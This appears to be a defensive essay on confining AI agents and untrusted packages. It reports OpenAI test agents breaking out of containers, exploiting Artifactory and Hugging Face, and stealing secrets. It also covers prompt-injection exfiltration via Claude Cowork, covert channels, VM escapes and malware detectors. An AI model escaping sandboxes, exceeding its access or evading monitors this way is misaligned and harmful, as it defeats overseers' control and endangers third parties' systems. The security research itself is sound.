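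The agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage on 4 July. Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and started a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. They removed a password that many containers shared and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. Less than 47 hours later, just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different zero-day in Artifactory.

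On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and the agents guessed that it might also hold answers to the test. Over the next three days, they uploaded datasets that exploited the servers Hugging Face uses to process them. The first file made a server return its own credentials, and later ones made servers run the agents' commands. The agents ran code on 41 of these servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

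Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI began investigating only after an alert on 19 July about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. The alert came 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and six days after the intrusion had ended. OpenAI began stopping the test five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of a container and take over the server it ran on.

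The controls failed at different times and in different ways:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Containers around the agents | On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine in which their test sandbox ran. |
| Rules on outgoing connections | They blocked one of those agents when it tried to reach the internet directly. It got out through Artifactory instead. |
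| Artifactory | Agents got past its restrictions repeatedly, using several zero-days. |
| Alerts | Staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. The alert on 19 July led to the shutdown. |
| Isolation at Modal, an outside cloud company | Agents took over one customer's container. Modal says its platform's isolation held. |

The firewall blocked the agent's own connection, as intended, but it could not stop Artifactory from making the same connection for the agent, because Artifactory was meant to fetch things from outside.

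This matters for the defence described earlier, because Artifactory had much the same role as the fetcher. On 13 July agents attacked Artifactory by having it fetch a specially made Ruby package, and it processed part of the contents before checking that this was safe. The agents could then run code on Artifactory and steal the key that signs its administrators' tokens. In another attack they got it to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no sign that anything ran the false image. A gate could catch such a swap by checking the image's hash, if it got the correct hash from somewhere other than Artifactory.

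Security scanners are vulnerable in the same way. The security newsletter tl;dr sec, in *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*, describes a researcher's demonstration attack on a scanner made by Snyk. The researcher put a command in a configuration file for tool servers, and the scanner ran the command while examining the file. Snyk has fixed the flaw.

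### Whether a virtual machine is enough

In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself. Its own network filter had failed, while the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had held. It pointed out that gVisor and seccomp had withstood well-resourced attackers for years before AI agents existed. Three months later, Dinaburg concluded that a virtual machine alone is no longer enough to contain a highly capable agent.

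These conclusions rest on different evidence. Anthropic's comes from about two years of running products for customers, its own security exercises and reports from outside researchers. It covers gVisor and the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows, none of which Dinaburg tested. But probably few of Anthropic's customers have had an agent attack the hypervisor for 12 hours, and the record can't include escapes that nobody noticed. The record also predates any test of GPT-5.6-Cyber on a virtual machine. Anthropic mentions that Claude models have sometimes "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but doesn't explain which sandbox or how.

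Dinaburg's evidence comes from a determined attack by a strong model on one computer. It shows that such escapes are possible and can take less than a day, but not how often they would succeed on other machines. The target was also easy in some respects. QEMU can imitate a lot of old hardware, and each imitated device adds code that might contain a bug. According to another reader's comment under Schneier's post, the QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that the faulty QEMU feature was needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 and should be retired.

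The OpenAI incident partly supports Anthropic's rule that the weakest part is the one a company builds itself. Agents broke out of containers and took control inside a virtual machine, but OpenAI reports no escape from a virtual machine through its hypervisor. The decisive failure was in a supporting service, which does not fit the rule because the service was a widely used commercial product. A better rule might be that the weak parts are those whose designers did not expect hostile code to attack them from inside.

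The disagreement is also narrower than Dinaburg's title suggests. Dinaburg recommends virtual machines designed for security, such as Firecracker, combined with other restrictions. On 20 July, OpenAI likewise required all work in the affected research environment to run in small virtual machines. There is strong evidence against relying on a general-purpose virtual machine with many features on a host that gets fixes late, but much weaker evidence against relying on a minimal one on an up-to-date host, where the one reported attack failed. Anthropic's good record is still a poor guide to the future, because the attackers Anthropic describes did not have these models.

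### Exploits prepared in advance

Dinaburg's result might seem to overstate the danger from incoming code, because a malicious package can't spend 12 hours reading source code and abandoning approaches that fail.

However, the attacker can have an AI do that work beforehand. Dinaburg's agent was looking for a reliable, reusable exploit. An attacker could run a similar search on a copy of the victim's sandbox and put only the finished exploit into a package. Copies are often easy to make, because Debian, QEMU and Firecracker are free to download and Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox.

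AI has already helped find such a flaw in advance. Cyera's *Escaping the Guest* describes how the company's researchers adapted language models to trace how data moves through a program. The models found a serious flaw in VirtualBox, another program for running virtual machines, and the researchers then wrote code that exploited it to crash the hypervisor. Crashing the hypervisor falls short of escaping the virtual machine, but Cyera did this work without access to any victim's machine.

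The OpenAI incident also shows that agents can reuse each other's discoveries. After an agent made a Hugging Face server return its credentials, agents in separate test runs repeated the technique. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to become administrators of Artifactory again without having to find the original flaw.

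A prepared exploit is still unreliable for a single attempt on an unknown machine. It may depend on a particular kernel version or processor. When OpenAI's agents used the public kernel exploit on 19 July, they first had to adapt it to their machine. A fixed payload could do this only if its author had planned for that machine. A failed exploit may also freeze the host, as happened several times in Dinaburg's test, and somebody may investigate. These problems matter less to an attacker who publishes a package that thousands of people will install and who needs only some of their machines to match.

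Limited access to strong models also constrains attackers. Dinaburg had early access to a model that was not generally available. OpenAI still advises companies to treat attacks by groups of cooperating agents as a credible near-term threat.

Preparation also changes which defences are useful. Dinaburg recommends short runs, which give a live agent less time to find a way out, but a finished exploit may need only seconds. Cutting off the internet would have kept Dinaburg's agent from downloading source code and research papers, but a payload that already contains its exploit does not need them. The payload would still have trouble sending out what it stole, unless it had also taken over the component that blocks the connection.

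### Smaller boundaries, faster patches and independent layers

A smaller boundary leaves an attacker less code to search for bugs. Firecracker's result is encouraging, but Dinaburg's stripped-down QEMU was still breached, so removing features from a large program may achieve less than using one designed to be small. The same applies to services around the sandbox. OpenAI first blocked its research containers from using Artifactory and then removed it from that environment. In the proposed defence, the gate could place approved packages in a folder that the agent's sandbox can only read, so the sandbox would not need to contact a package service.

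Faster patching would have removed many of the flaws in these cases. Januscape was already public when Dinaburg's agent used it, fixes existed for both libslirp flaws in the second escape, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a container on 19 July through a known kernel flaw. Attackers can also learn from every fix where the bug was. Dinaburg's agent built part of an exploit from a fix that nobody had labelled as a security fix, so an operator who installs only fixes with CVE numbers would not have installed that one. Dinaburg now considers a rapidly updated distribution a requirement.

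Keeping up with patches is difficult, however. IST's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026) describes a record surge in Microsoft's monthly security fixes that summer. Patching also doesn't protect against zero-days, and the rebuilt Artifactory lasted less than two days. The newest version isn't always the safest either. People who installed Nx during one four-hour period got an unsafe release. Operators have to install kernel fixes quickly while holding back new packages long enough to examine them.

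Independent layers help because an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose an attack has a chance p<sub>1</sub> of getting through one layer and p<sub>2</sub> of getting through another. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through both is p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>. Now suppose there is also a chance c that the attack finds a way round both layers at once, such as a service that both of them trust. The total becomes

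P = c + (1 − c)p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>.

If a sandbox has two independent layers that each fail one time in ten, and nothing bypasses both, the chance of an escape is 1 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that something bypasses both layers, the total rises to almost 6 percent, and strengthening either layer hardly changes it. These numbers are only illustrative, but OpenAI had this problem: its containers and firewall were separate controls, and Artifactory offered a way past both.

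Layers can also depend on each other in less visible ways. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists in Claude Cowork's virtual machine, four rely on the guest's kernel, so a payload that took over that kernel could disable all four. Anthropic therefore keeps those four simple and relies mainly on the two that work from outside the virtual machine. OpenAI's new design likewise restricts the network both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, and aims to prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network rules.

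Monitoring limits how long an escape can continue. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read the reasoning its models write as they work. It estimates that these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A malicious package writes no reasoning, so a monitor has to rely on its behaviour. OpenAI is also adding sensors to detect programs gaining new rights on a server, and decoys that raise an alarm when anything accesses them. Both could detect an escaped payload as well as an escaped agent.

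## Harm that an intact sandbox lets through

Suppose a sandbox's kernel, hypervisor and network filter have no bugs, and no program inside it can do anything the policy forbids. The package for reading instrument files runs there with the permissions its task requires. It can read the instrument data, write to the project folder and contact the online service the agent uses to deliver its summary.

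If the package is hostile, it can still falsify the summary or delete the user's data. It can hide a copy of the readings in something that is allowed to leave the sandbox, or plant a file in the project folder that does damage when the user later opens the folder with a program outside the sandbox. None of this is an escape, because the policy permits every step. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, a post for the cloud company Vercel, argues that a sandbox also needs egress control (rules on what may leave over the network), because isolation alone confines the process but not the effects of what it does.

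### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs a program that belongs to somebody else. Even if the program can access only the data the customer gives it, it may produce wrong results or pass the data to its owner. Wrong results leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run any program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

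- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program. Its owner gets a copy, so the program could encode data in the amount.
- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. OpenAI's agents used Artifactory this way when they left messages for each other there.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it uses the processor, for example, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in its own speed.

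Later researchers often count storage channels as covert too. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing every bug would not remove them.

Lampson's simplest remedy was to stop the confined program from calling any other program, including the operating system, but this is impractical. A weaker rule lets it call other programs if each of them is either trusted or also confined. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines what goes into the channel. For example, a customer could work out the bill in advance from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down so that its speed reveals nothing. If masking is too inefficient, the operator can limit a covert channel's capacity and accept a small leak.

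Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only slightly, while closing covert channels imposes an unreasonable burden. That may be true of a program whose only legitimate channel is a bill. An agent's legitimate channels include free text, files and web requests, which are much harder to restrict without making the agent useless.

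### Slow channels and small secrets

Limiting a channel's capacity protects large files much better than it protects passwords and keys. A channel that carries C bits per second needs

T = n / C

seconds to transmit n bits. At one bit per second, a 256-bit cryptographic key leaks in 256 seconds, a little over four minutes, while a 30-megabyte file would take more than seven years. If the operator slows the channel to one bit per minute, the file would take over 450 years, but the key still gets out in four hours and 16 minutes. To keep the key in for a year, the operator would have to hold the channel below one bit every 34 hours.

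Adding noise does not help much either. Lampson pointed out that suitable coding makes a noisy channel reliable as long as the program has any effect at all on the system. If noise flips 11 percent of the bits at random, the channel's capacity falls by half, so the key takes about twice as long to leak. The attacker may not need the whole key. With 200 of its 256 bits, they could find the other 56 by trying every possibility, if they can check each guess quickly.

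Replacing keys frequently is more effective, because a key is useless once it expires. If a key is valid for an hour, a channel that carries one bit per minute can leak less than a quarter of it before it expires.

A leak also requires more than a channel. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

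S is access to a secret, T is the trigger that activates the malicious behaviour, A is the authority to act, E is a permitted path out, and R is an adversary who can receive and decode the result. The operator can often remove S for credentials by keeping them outside the sandbox. The instrument data has to be inside, so its protection depends largely on E and R.

### What an allowed destination grants

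Operators usually restrict E with an allowlist, which lists the destinations a sandbox may contact and blocks the rest. Some paths are easy to forget, such as the domain name system (DNS), where a computer looks up a website's address before connecting to it. A program can send data out by encoding it in the names it looks up. Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, demonstrated this technique, called DNS tunnelling, against the sandbox of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents.

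In the Claude Cowork case, the data went to Anthropic's own API, which Anthropic had deliberately put on Cowork's allowlist because the product cannot work without it. Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack on a user who had given Cowork a folder of confidential property documents. The user also uploaded a Word file that was disguised as a skill and contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and used the attacker's API key to upload a loan document to Anthropic, without Cowork ever asking the user for approval. The network filter let the request through because the domain was approved, and the document arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

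The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so its tests show only that the attack was possible.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described this route in October 2025, when it affected code execution in claude.ai. The post also suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed the original report within an hour as out of scope, but said five days later that this had been a mistake.

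Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Code in the sandbox can use any function it can reach on an approved domain. Approving Anthropic's API so that Cowork could call the model also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Approving GitHub so that an agent can download code may also allow uploads, which the Nx payload used to publish its victims' credentials.

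Anthropic's fix resembles the earlier suggestion. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell requests from Cowork apart from those of other customers. However, a payload that took over the guest kernel might be able to bypass the proxy.

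Like Airlock, some commercial sandboxes add credentials to requests for approved destinations, so they should check those destinations every time. *SC Media's Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes one that did not. When a developer approved an add-on for an agent, Docker Sandboxes recorded the approved domains but did not check them again on later runs. A malicious update to the add-on could therefore redirect requests to an attacker's server, and Docker would send the developer's key there without asking. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval in which something approved can change before it is used. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, and Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026.

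### The Vercel finding: faulty boundary or faulty policy

Vercel Sandbox runs untrusted code in Firecracker virtual machines and enforces its network rules outside them. In October 2026 the security startup AIR announced a way to get data past those rules. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the researchers designed a digital certificate, a file computers use to prove their identity, that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. The certificate could make that server send a request carrying the data to the attacker's server, without the sandbox contacting the attacker's server directly. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to find a fix.

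If an escape means gaining access that the policy forbids, the policy was at fault here, not the boundary. *Vercel's Sandbox firewall* explains that, for an ordinary approved domain, the firewall reads only the server name that a program announces at the start of an encrypted connection. The documentation, last updated a month before AIR's announcement, warns that this name does not determine which application behind the server handles the request. The firewall enforced its rule about names, but the rule allowed a server that could pass data to others.

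There is a reasonable case for the opposite answer. The same documentation calls the firewall a critical tool for preventing data exfiltration. In August, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break its sandbox, and listed data exfiltration as one way to defeat the network boundary. A customer who relied on those statements could fairly say that the boundary had failed. Anthropic, in its account of the Cowork case, says both that the sandbox worked perfectly and that its own proxy was the part that failed.

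It is hard to separate a sandbox failure from harm that an intact sandbox lets through, because operators want a form of noninterference (secret data should not affect what outsiders can observe), while a firewall can enforce only rules about connections. A leak over a permitted connection is a fault in the sandbox if "policy" means what the operator wants, but not if it means the rule the software checks.

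*GitLab's Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since patched, in sandbox software that Anthropic publishes. If the policy listed no allowed domains, the software didn't properly enforce the network restrictions, so programs could make connections the policy forbade.

Fixing a faulty policy may require each operator to change their own rules. Vercel's customers can remove an approved domain, or have the firewall decrypt and inspect requests to it. Decryption might also stop AIR's technique, because the firewall then makes its own connection to the server.

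### Files that trusted programs act on

Code in a sandbox can also cause harm outside it without any network connection. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings by the company Pillar Security about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the findings, the agent wrote a file in the project folder, as its policy allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it.

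In one of these cases, the agent altered the project's interpreter, the program that runs Python code, which many projects keep in their own folder. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then started the altered version while looking for available interpreters. In the other three cases, configuration files led Cursor or Antigravity to run commands outside the sandbox.

The remaining findings had different causes. Several agents could reach the container engine Docker and use its broad rights on the user's machine. Codex treated a Git command as safe because of its name, although some of the command's options were dangerous. Antigravity's sandbox on the Mac blocked only the operations on a list, and the list was incomplete.

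Pillar, which sells a product that monitors such interactions, gives no success rates. But the flaws were real, since Cursor and OpenAI fixed theirs and Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid. Google lowered the severity of both because it considered them difficult to exploit. In one case, it said an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. That is less reassuring for an agent that routinely fetches strangers' code. A malicious package needs no prompt injection, because its payload can write the file itself.

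NVIDIA recommends blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. This would stop some of these attacks, but probably not the one with the altered interpreter. It also requires a complete list of dangerous files, which is hard to compile, as Antigravity's incomplete list shows. Cohen and colleagues recommend another remedy, running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. This resembles Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or confined too.

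A sandbox limits what a program does while it runs but does not make the program's output safe, so anything that leaves the sandbox remains untrusted. After the agent has summarised the instrument data, the user could copy out the summary as plain text and delete the rest, or open the project folder only in a sandboxed editor. The inspector's verdict is also untrusted, because the inspector has handled hostile material.

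Information-flow control, which *Flowsh* (2026) applies to an agent's command shell, gives the rule a formal version. The system labels each piece of data as public (L) or secret (H), and as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When data combines, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. If the readings are secret and trusted, and the package is public and untrusted, then

(H, T) ⊔ (L, U) = (H, U),

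where ⊔ stands for combination. The summary is therefore both secret and untrusted. One possible policy lets secret data go to an unauthorised reader only if no untrusted material influenced the decision to send it. Under that policy the user may receive the summary, but the package cannot cause the agent to send it to a stranger.

### Whether a useful agent can be fully confined

There is a simple argument that it cannot:

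1. Useful work produces an output for somebody outside the sandbox, and often needs a connection as well.
2. Hostile code can influence that output or connection in ways that an outsider can observe. If it can choose among N distinguishable outputs, it can convey log<sub>2</sub> N bits.
3. The sandbox contains something that the outsider should not learn.
4. Therefore, hostile code can leak at least part of it.

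The first premise is hard to deny, since an agent without any output is useless. Masking can weaken the second premise, but complete masking would require the caller to determine the whole output. The caller can do this for a bill but not for the summary, since a caller who could determine the summary would not need the agent.

The third premise is the easiest for an operator to make false. If only the data's owner receives the output and nobody else can observe the sandbox, no secret leaks, although the result may still be wrong. The operator can also give the agent outside connections and private data at different times. Tuttle suggests allowing access to a package registry during setup and removing it before untrusted code runs. In the instrument example, the agent would install the package, lose its network connection, and then receive the readings. The sandbox must never go back online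 with those readings inside, because Lampson's analysis requires that a confined program keep no memory between calls.

This arrangement works for a summary that only the user will read, but not if the agent has to search the web while it analyses the data or send the result to a third party. Even a trustworthy recipient may pass the data on. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents can access, states that its information-flow checks do not control a recipient after delivery. The approved server in AIR's demonstration illustrates why this matters. The argument therefore holds for agents that handle private data, untrusted code and outside connections at the same time, as many useful agents do.

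### Narrow, typed and human-checked channels

A defender could reply that full confinement is unnecessary if a person checks every output, or if every output is limited to certain types of data or to very few bits.

Human checks can catch a false statement or an unexpected attachment, but hidden data is harder to see. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that ordinary content filters would pass a text that encodes a key in its whitespace, because they check for forbidden content, not hidden bits. A human reader would probably miss the key too. Reading the agent's answer is not enough either, because tool calls can send data out without leaving any trace in the answer, as *Silent Egress* (2026) demonstrates. People who have to approve each call instead soon stop paying attention, as Claude Code's users did.

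Typed channels are good at keeping out instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses strict data formats and labels that record each value's type, so that the system can relax its restrictions for some values. A field that can contain only a number cannot carry a sentence telling the agent to upload a file, but it can still carry a secret. If the package reports 26 measurements, each with three final digits that are finer than the instrument's real precision, it can set those 78 digits freely. They can hold about 259 bits, enough for the whole 256-bit key. Someone who noticed this channel could close it by rounding the measurements.

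Very narrow channels protect large files, and they can protect keys if the operator also limits how often code uses the channels. A program allowed one yes-or-no answer per day would need 256 days to leak a 256-bit key, so replacing the key every month would defeat the attack. But one bit is enough to do harm if the answer matters. If the question is whether a package is safe to install, a single false "yes" lets the malicious code in.

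## What an automated audit can tell about a piece of code

No automated audit can judge every program correctly, and this is provable. In practice, though, most errors occur because harmful packages use largely the same functions as harmless ones.

### Why no detector is always right

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not how their text looks, so it covers properties such as sending a file to a stranger's server.

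The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every program. Applied to sending files, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose an inspector always decides correctly whether a program sends a file.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P without network access and then sends a file.
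3. If P finishes, the new program sends the file. If P runs forever, it never gets that far.
4. The inspector's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether P finishes. No algorithm can work that out for every P, so no such inspector exists.

Fred Cohen, an early researcher of computer viruses, gave a more direct argument in *Computer Viruses* (1987). A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Suppose the detector D answers "virus" or "clean" for every program, and let V be this program:

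> If D(V) = "virus", stop. Otherwise, infect another program.

A program V can be written to run a virus detector D on its own code. If D classifies V as a virus, V stops without infecting anything, so D has raised a false alarm. If D classifies V as clean, V infects another program, so D has missed a virus. A malicious package could likewise carry a copy of the inspector, run it on the package's own code, and steal credentials only after a clean verdict.

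The argument requires V to contain a copy of D, so keeping D secret or flagging any program that contains it might be enough of a defence. The argument also builds a different V for each detector, so it leaves open whether every virus has some detector that catches it without error. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that some viruses have no such detector.

"An Undetectable Computer Virus" (Chess and White, 2000) describes a virus that changes as it spreads. Each copy runs a subroutine on itself and spreads only if the subroutine returns "clean". When it spreads, it replaces the subroutine with an arbitrary program, so for any detector C, some possible copy uses C as its subroutine. If C flags that copy, the copy does nothing, so C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "clean", the copy spreads, so C has missed a virus. Even a defender who has a sample of this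 virus and understands it completely therefore cannot write a detector that catches every copy and never flags a harmless program.

These results may limit auditing less in practice than they seem to. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a detector could in principle check them all, although one kilobyte of memory already has about 10<sup>2466</sup>. More importantly, the proofs concern detectors that must be right about every program, and they don't show that any particular package is hard to judge. If some false alarms are acceptable, a detector can catch Chess and White's virus by flagging every program built the same way.

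### What the limit leaves open

An inspector can get around the limit by rejecting everything it cannot prove safe. It then never admits a program that breaks the rule, but it also rejects harmless programs when it fails to find a proof. It would probably reject the package for reading instrument files. A Python program can assemble a function's name while it runs and then call that function, and many scientific packages include compiled C code, so it is difficult to prove that no run ever sends data out. An agent limited to packages that pass this inspection would have few to work with.

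Another way is to restrict the language so that proofs become easy. LACUNA's compiler does this for Scala code. Linux does it for eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the kernel. A verifier follows the paths through each program and rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. But developers have to write or rewrite their code to fit the restrictions, and hardly any code on PyPI meets them.

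*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) makes the code's author responsible for proving it safe. The recipient publishes a safety policy, the author attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it, and the recipient runs a small program that checks the proof. Finding a proof can take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it. If someone tampers with the code, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy. But few people who publish free packages have any reason to produce proofs. The policy must also be written in formal logic, which works well for rules about which memory a program may access, but much less well for a requirement that the program do what its description promises.

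All three approaches also need a definition of harm. Uploading the user's readings is theft if the package claims only to read files, but it is the advertised feature of a backup package. Detecting every upload correctly would therefore not be enough for the gate to distinguish theft from backup.

### Four ways to examine the unfamiliar package

Take again the instrument package that secretly uploads every file it reads.

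Static analysis examines the code without running it. A simple tool searches for suspicious patterns, such as web addresses or functions that open connections. It would flag the upload, but also a harmless check for updates. Taint analysis is more selective. It marks data from a sensitive source, here the contents of the instrument file, and follows it through assignments and function calls. It raises an alarm only if marked data can reach a sink, such as a function that sends a web request. The update check would pass because it sends nothing from the file. However, the analysis may find no path to a sink in a package that disguises its code or generates it while running, as Nguyen, Ho and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025).

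An inspector can also install the package in a sandbox, use it and record what it does. Disguised code is much less of a problem here, because the package must open a real connection to send the file. But the inspector sees only what happens in that run. This package uploads nothing until somebody gives it an instrument file, and an inspector may not have one if the format is obscure. The payload could also wait for a certain date, or do nothing if it finds signs of a test environment.

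A trained classifier turns a package into a list of numbers and compares them with those of packages known to be malicious or harmless. The detector in Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues' *One Detector Fits All* (2025) counts calls to 215 security-related functions, checks for code that runs on installation and measures how random the text in the package looks. It computes a score from these numbers, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The instrument package might score low because it runs nothing on installation, disguises nothing and makes one web request, like many harmless packages.

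A language model can read a package's source code and description and judge whether the code does what the description says. This is the most natural way to catch the upload, since a program for reading files has no obvious need to send them anywhere. But the model can misinterpret code, miss a few lines in a large file, be misled by a comment that calls the upload a backup, or be manipulated by prompt injection.

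### Eleven tools on the same npm packages

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools, some in several variants, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign npm packages. The benign packages were popular ones, and the malicious ones came from research collections and mirror sites that still held packages npm had removed. Three experts reviewed the malicious set and removed 1,367 packages that turned out not to be malicious. To save time, they judged the code at places that GuardDog and OSSGadget, two of the tested tools, had flagged, which may favour those tools slightly.

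The study ranks tools by their F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged packages that are malicious, and recall (R), the share of malicious packages that the tool flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. One variant of the tool Packj has 98.69 percent recall and 50.41 percent precision. Their ordinary average is about 75 percent, but the F1 score is only 66.73 percent. The table gives the best variant of each tool that Guo and colleagues scored by F1.

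| Tool | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known malware | 98.24% | 93.82% | 95.98% |
| GuardDog | Rules and taint analysis | 96.99% | 89.92% | 93.32% |
| SAP | Trained classifier | 94.47% | 83.52% | 88.66% |
| ProfMal | Classifier using static analysis and test runs | 97.55% | 77.45% | 86.34% |
| MalPacDetector | Trained classifier | 98.00% | 73.81% | 84.20% |
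| Cerebro | Trained classifier | 99.23% | 58.80% | 73.85% |
| Packj | Running the package | 56.82% | 95.47% | 71.24% |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 50.41% | 91.56% | 65.02% |
| GENIE | Static data-flow queries | 99.76% | 46.14% | 63.10% |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 98.21% | 44.41% | 61.16% |

The remaining tool, EMPHunter, examines only installation scripts and ranks packages by how unusual their scripts are. When Guo and colleagues hid one malicious package among 111 benign ones, EMPHunter ranked it first 49 percent of the time and in the top ten 80 percent of the time.

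Guo and colleagues attribute most of the differences to the gap between what code can do and what it is for. A build tool and a remote-control program may both call the function that runs shell commands. Packj's static variant flags any package that uses functions of this kind, so it catches nearly all the malware but also flags more than 6,200 of the 7,288 benign packages. One of GENIE's rules for data theft requires at least three kinds of system information to flow into the same web request, so it misses attacks that steal only one or two kinds. GuardDog's taint analysis is a compromise because it looks for a path from sensitive data to the network, which is some evidence of intent but not proof.

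IntelGuard and SocketAI ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. SocketAI has the model criticise its own first assessment, which often led it to withdraw correct alarms, and it reads at most 20 files per package. IntelGuard shows the model similar cases from a collection based on more than 8,000 reports of earlier attacks. So how a system uses a model can matter more than which model it uses. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, and the commercial version may do better. IntelGuard's collection may also describe some of the attacks in the test, since both draw on publicly known malware. It would have fewer similar cases to retrieve for a new kind of attack.

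Some attacks were hard for most tools to detect. In 21 percent of the malicious packages, the whole attack was in the installation commands, so a tool that reads only JavaScript files could not detect it. Packages that check for signs of a test environment were among the hardest to detect. The tools caught 39.5 percent of them on average according to the study's detailed results, although its introduction gives 51.7 percent. ProfMal, which runs packages as part of its analysis, caught only 26 percent. Packj's static variant did well on these packages, which is unsurprising because it also flags most harmless ones.

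Such evasion was rare. Only 81 packages checked their environment, and 80 percent of the malware used none of the eight evasion techniques in the study. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm not requiring scans before publication, which gives attackers little reason to hide. If they are right, the scores would probably fall once many users put an inspector in front of their agents, because attackers could then test their malware against it.

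### Decay over time, and what combining tools adds

Several detectors did much worse on later malware. One SAP variant's recall fell from 87 percent on packages from 2021 to 39 percent on those from 2023, and ProfMal's fell from 90 to 66 percent. Cerebro's fell from 77 percent on packages from 2022 to 27 percent on those from 2024–25.

Malware became harder for the classifiers to detect between 2022 and 2023 because it became simpler. The average number of sensitive function calls per malicious package fell from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023. Many newer packages just run one shell command that downloads the rest of the attack. The classifiers had learned to recognise elaborate malware, and the simpler packages resembled ordinary code.

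IntelGuard's recall stayed above 91 percent from 2021 onwards, and GuardDog's recovered to 91 percent after a dip, which Guo and colleagues credit to updated rules. But they tested one version of each tool on packages from all years, and an attack is easier to detect when a tool's rules or examples already cover it than on the day it appears. GuardDog was also less steady on Python. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, reports that its recall was 94 percent on the main test set and 68 percent on a set of newer packages.

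Combining tools that miss different malicious packages can improve detection. The best pair in the npm study was IntelGuard and MalPacDetector. Flagging a package when either tool flagged it gave an F1 score of 97.02 percent, about one point above IntelGuard alone. Recall rose from 93.8 to 97.2 percent, while precision fell from 98.2 to 96.8 percent. GuardDog and SocketAI were both weaker individually but improved more when combined, reaching an F1 score of 95.79 percent.

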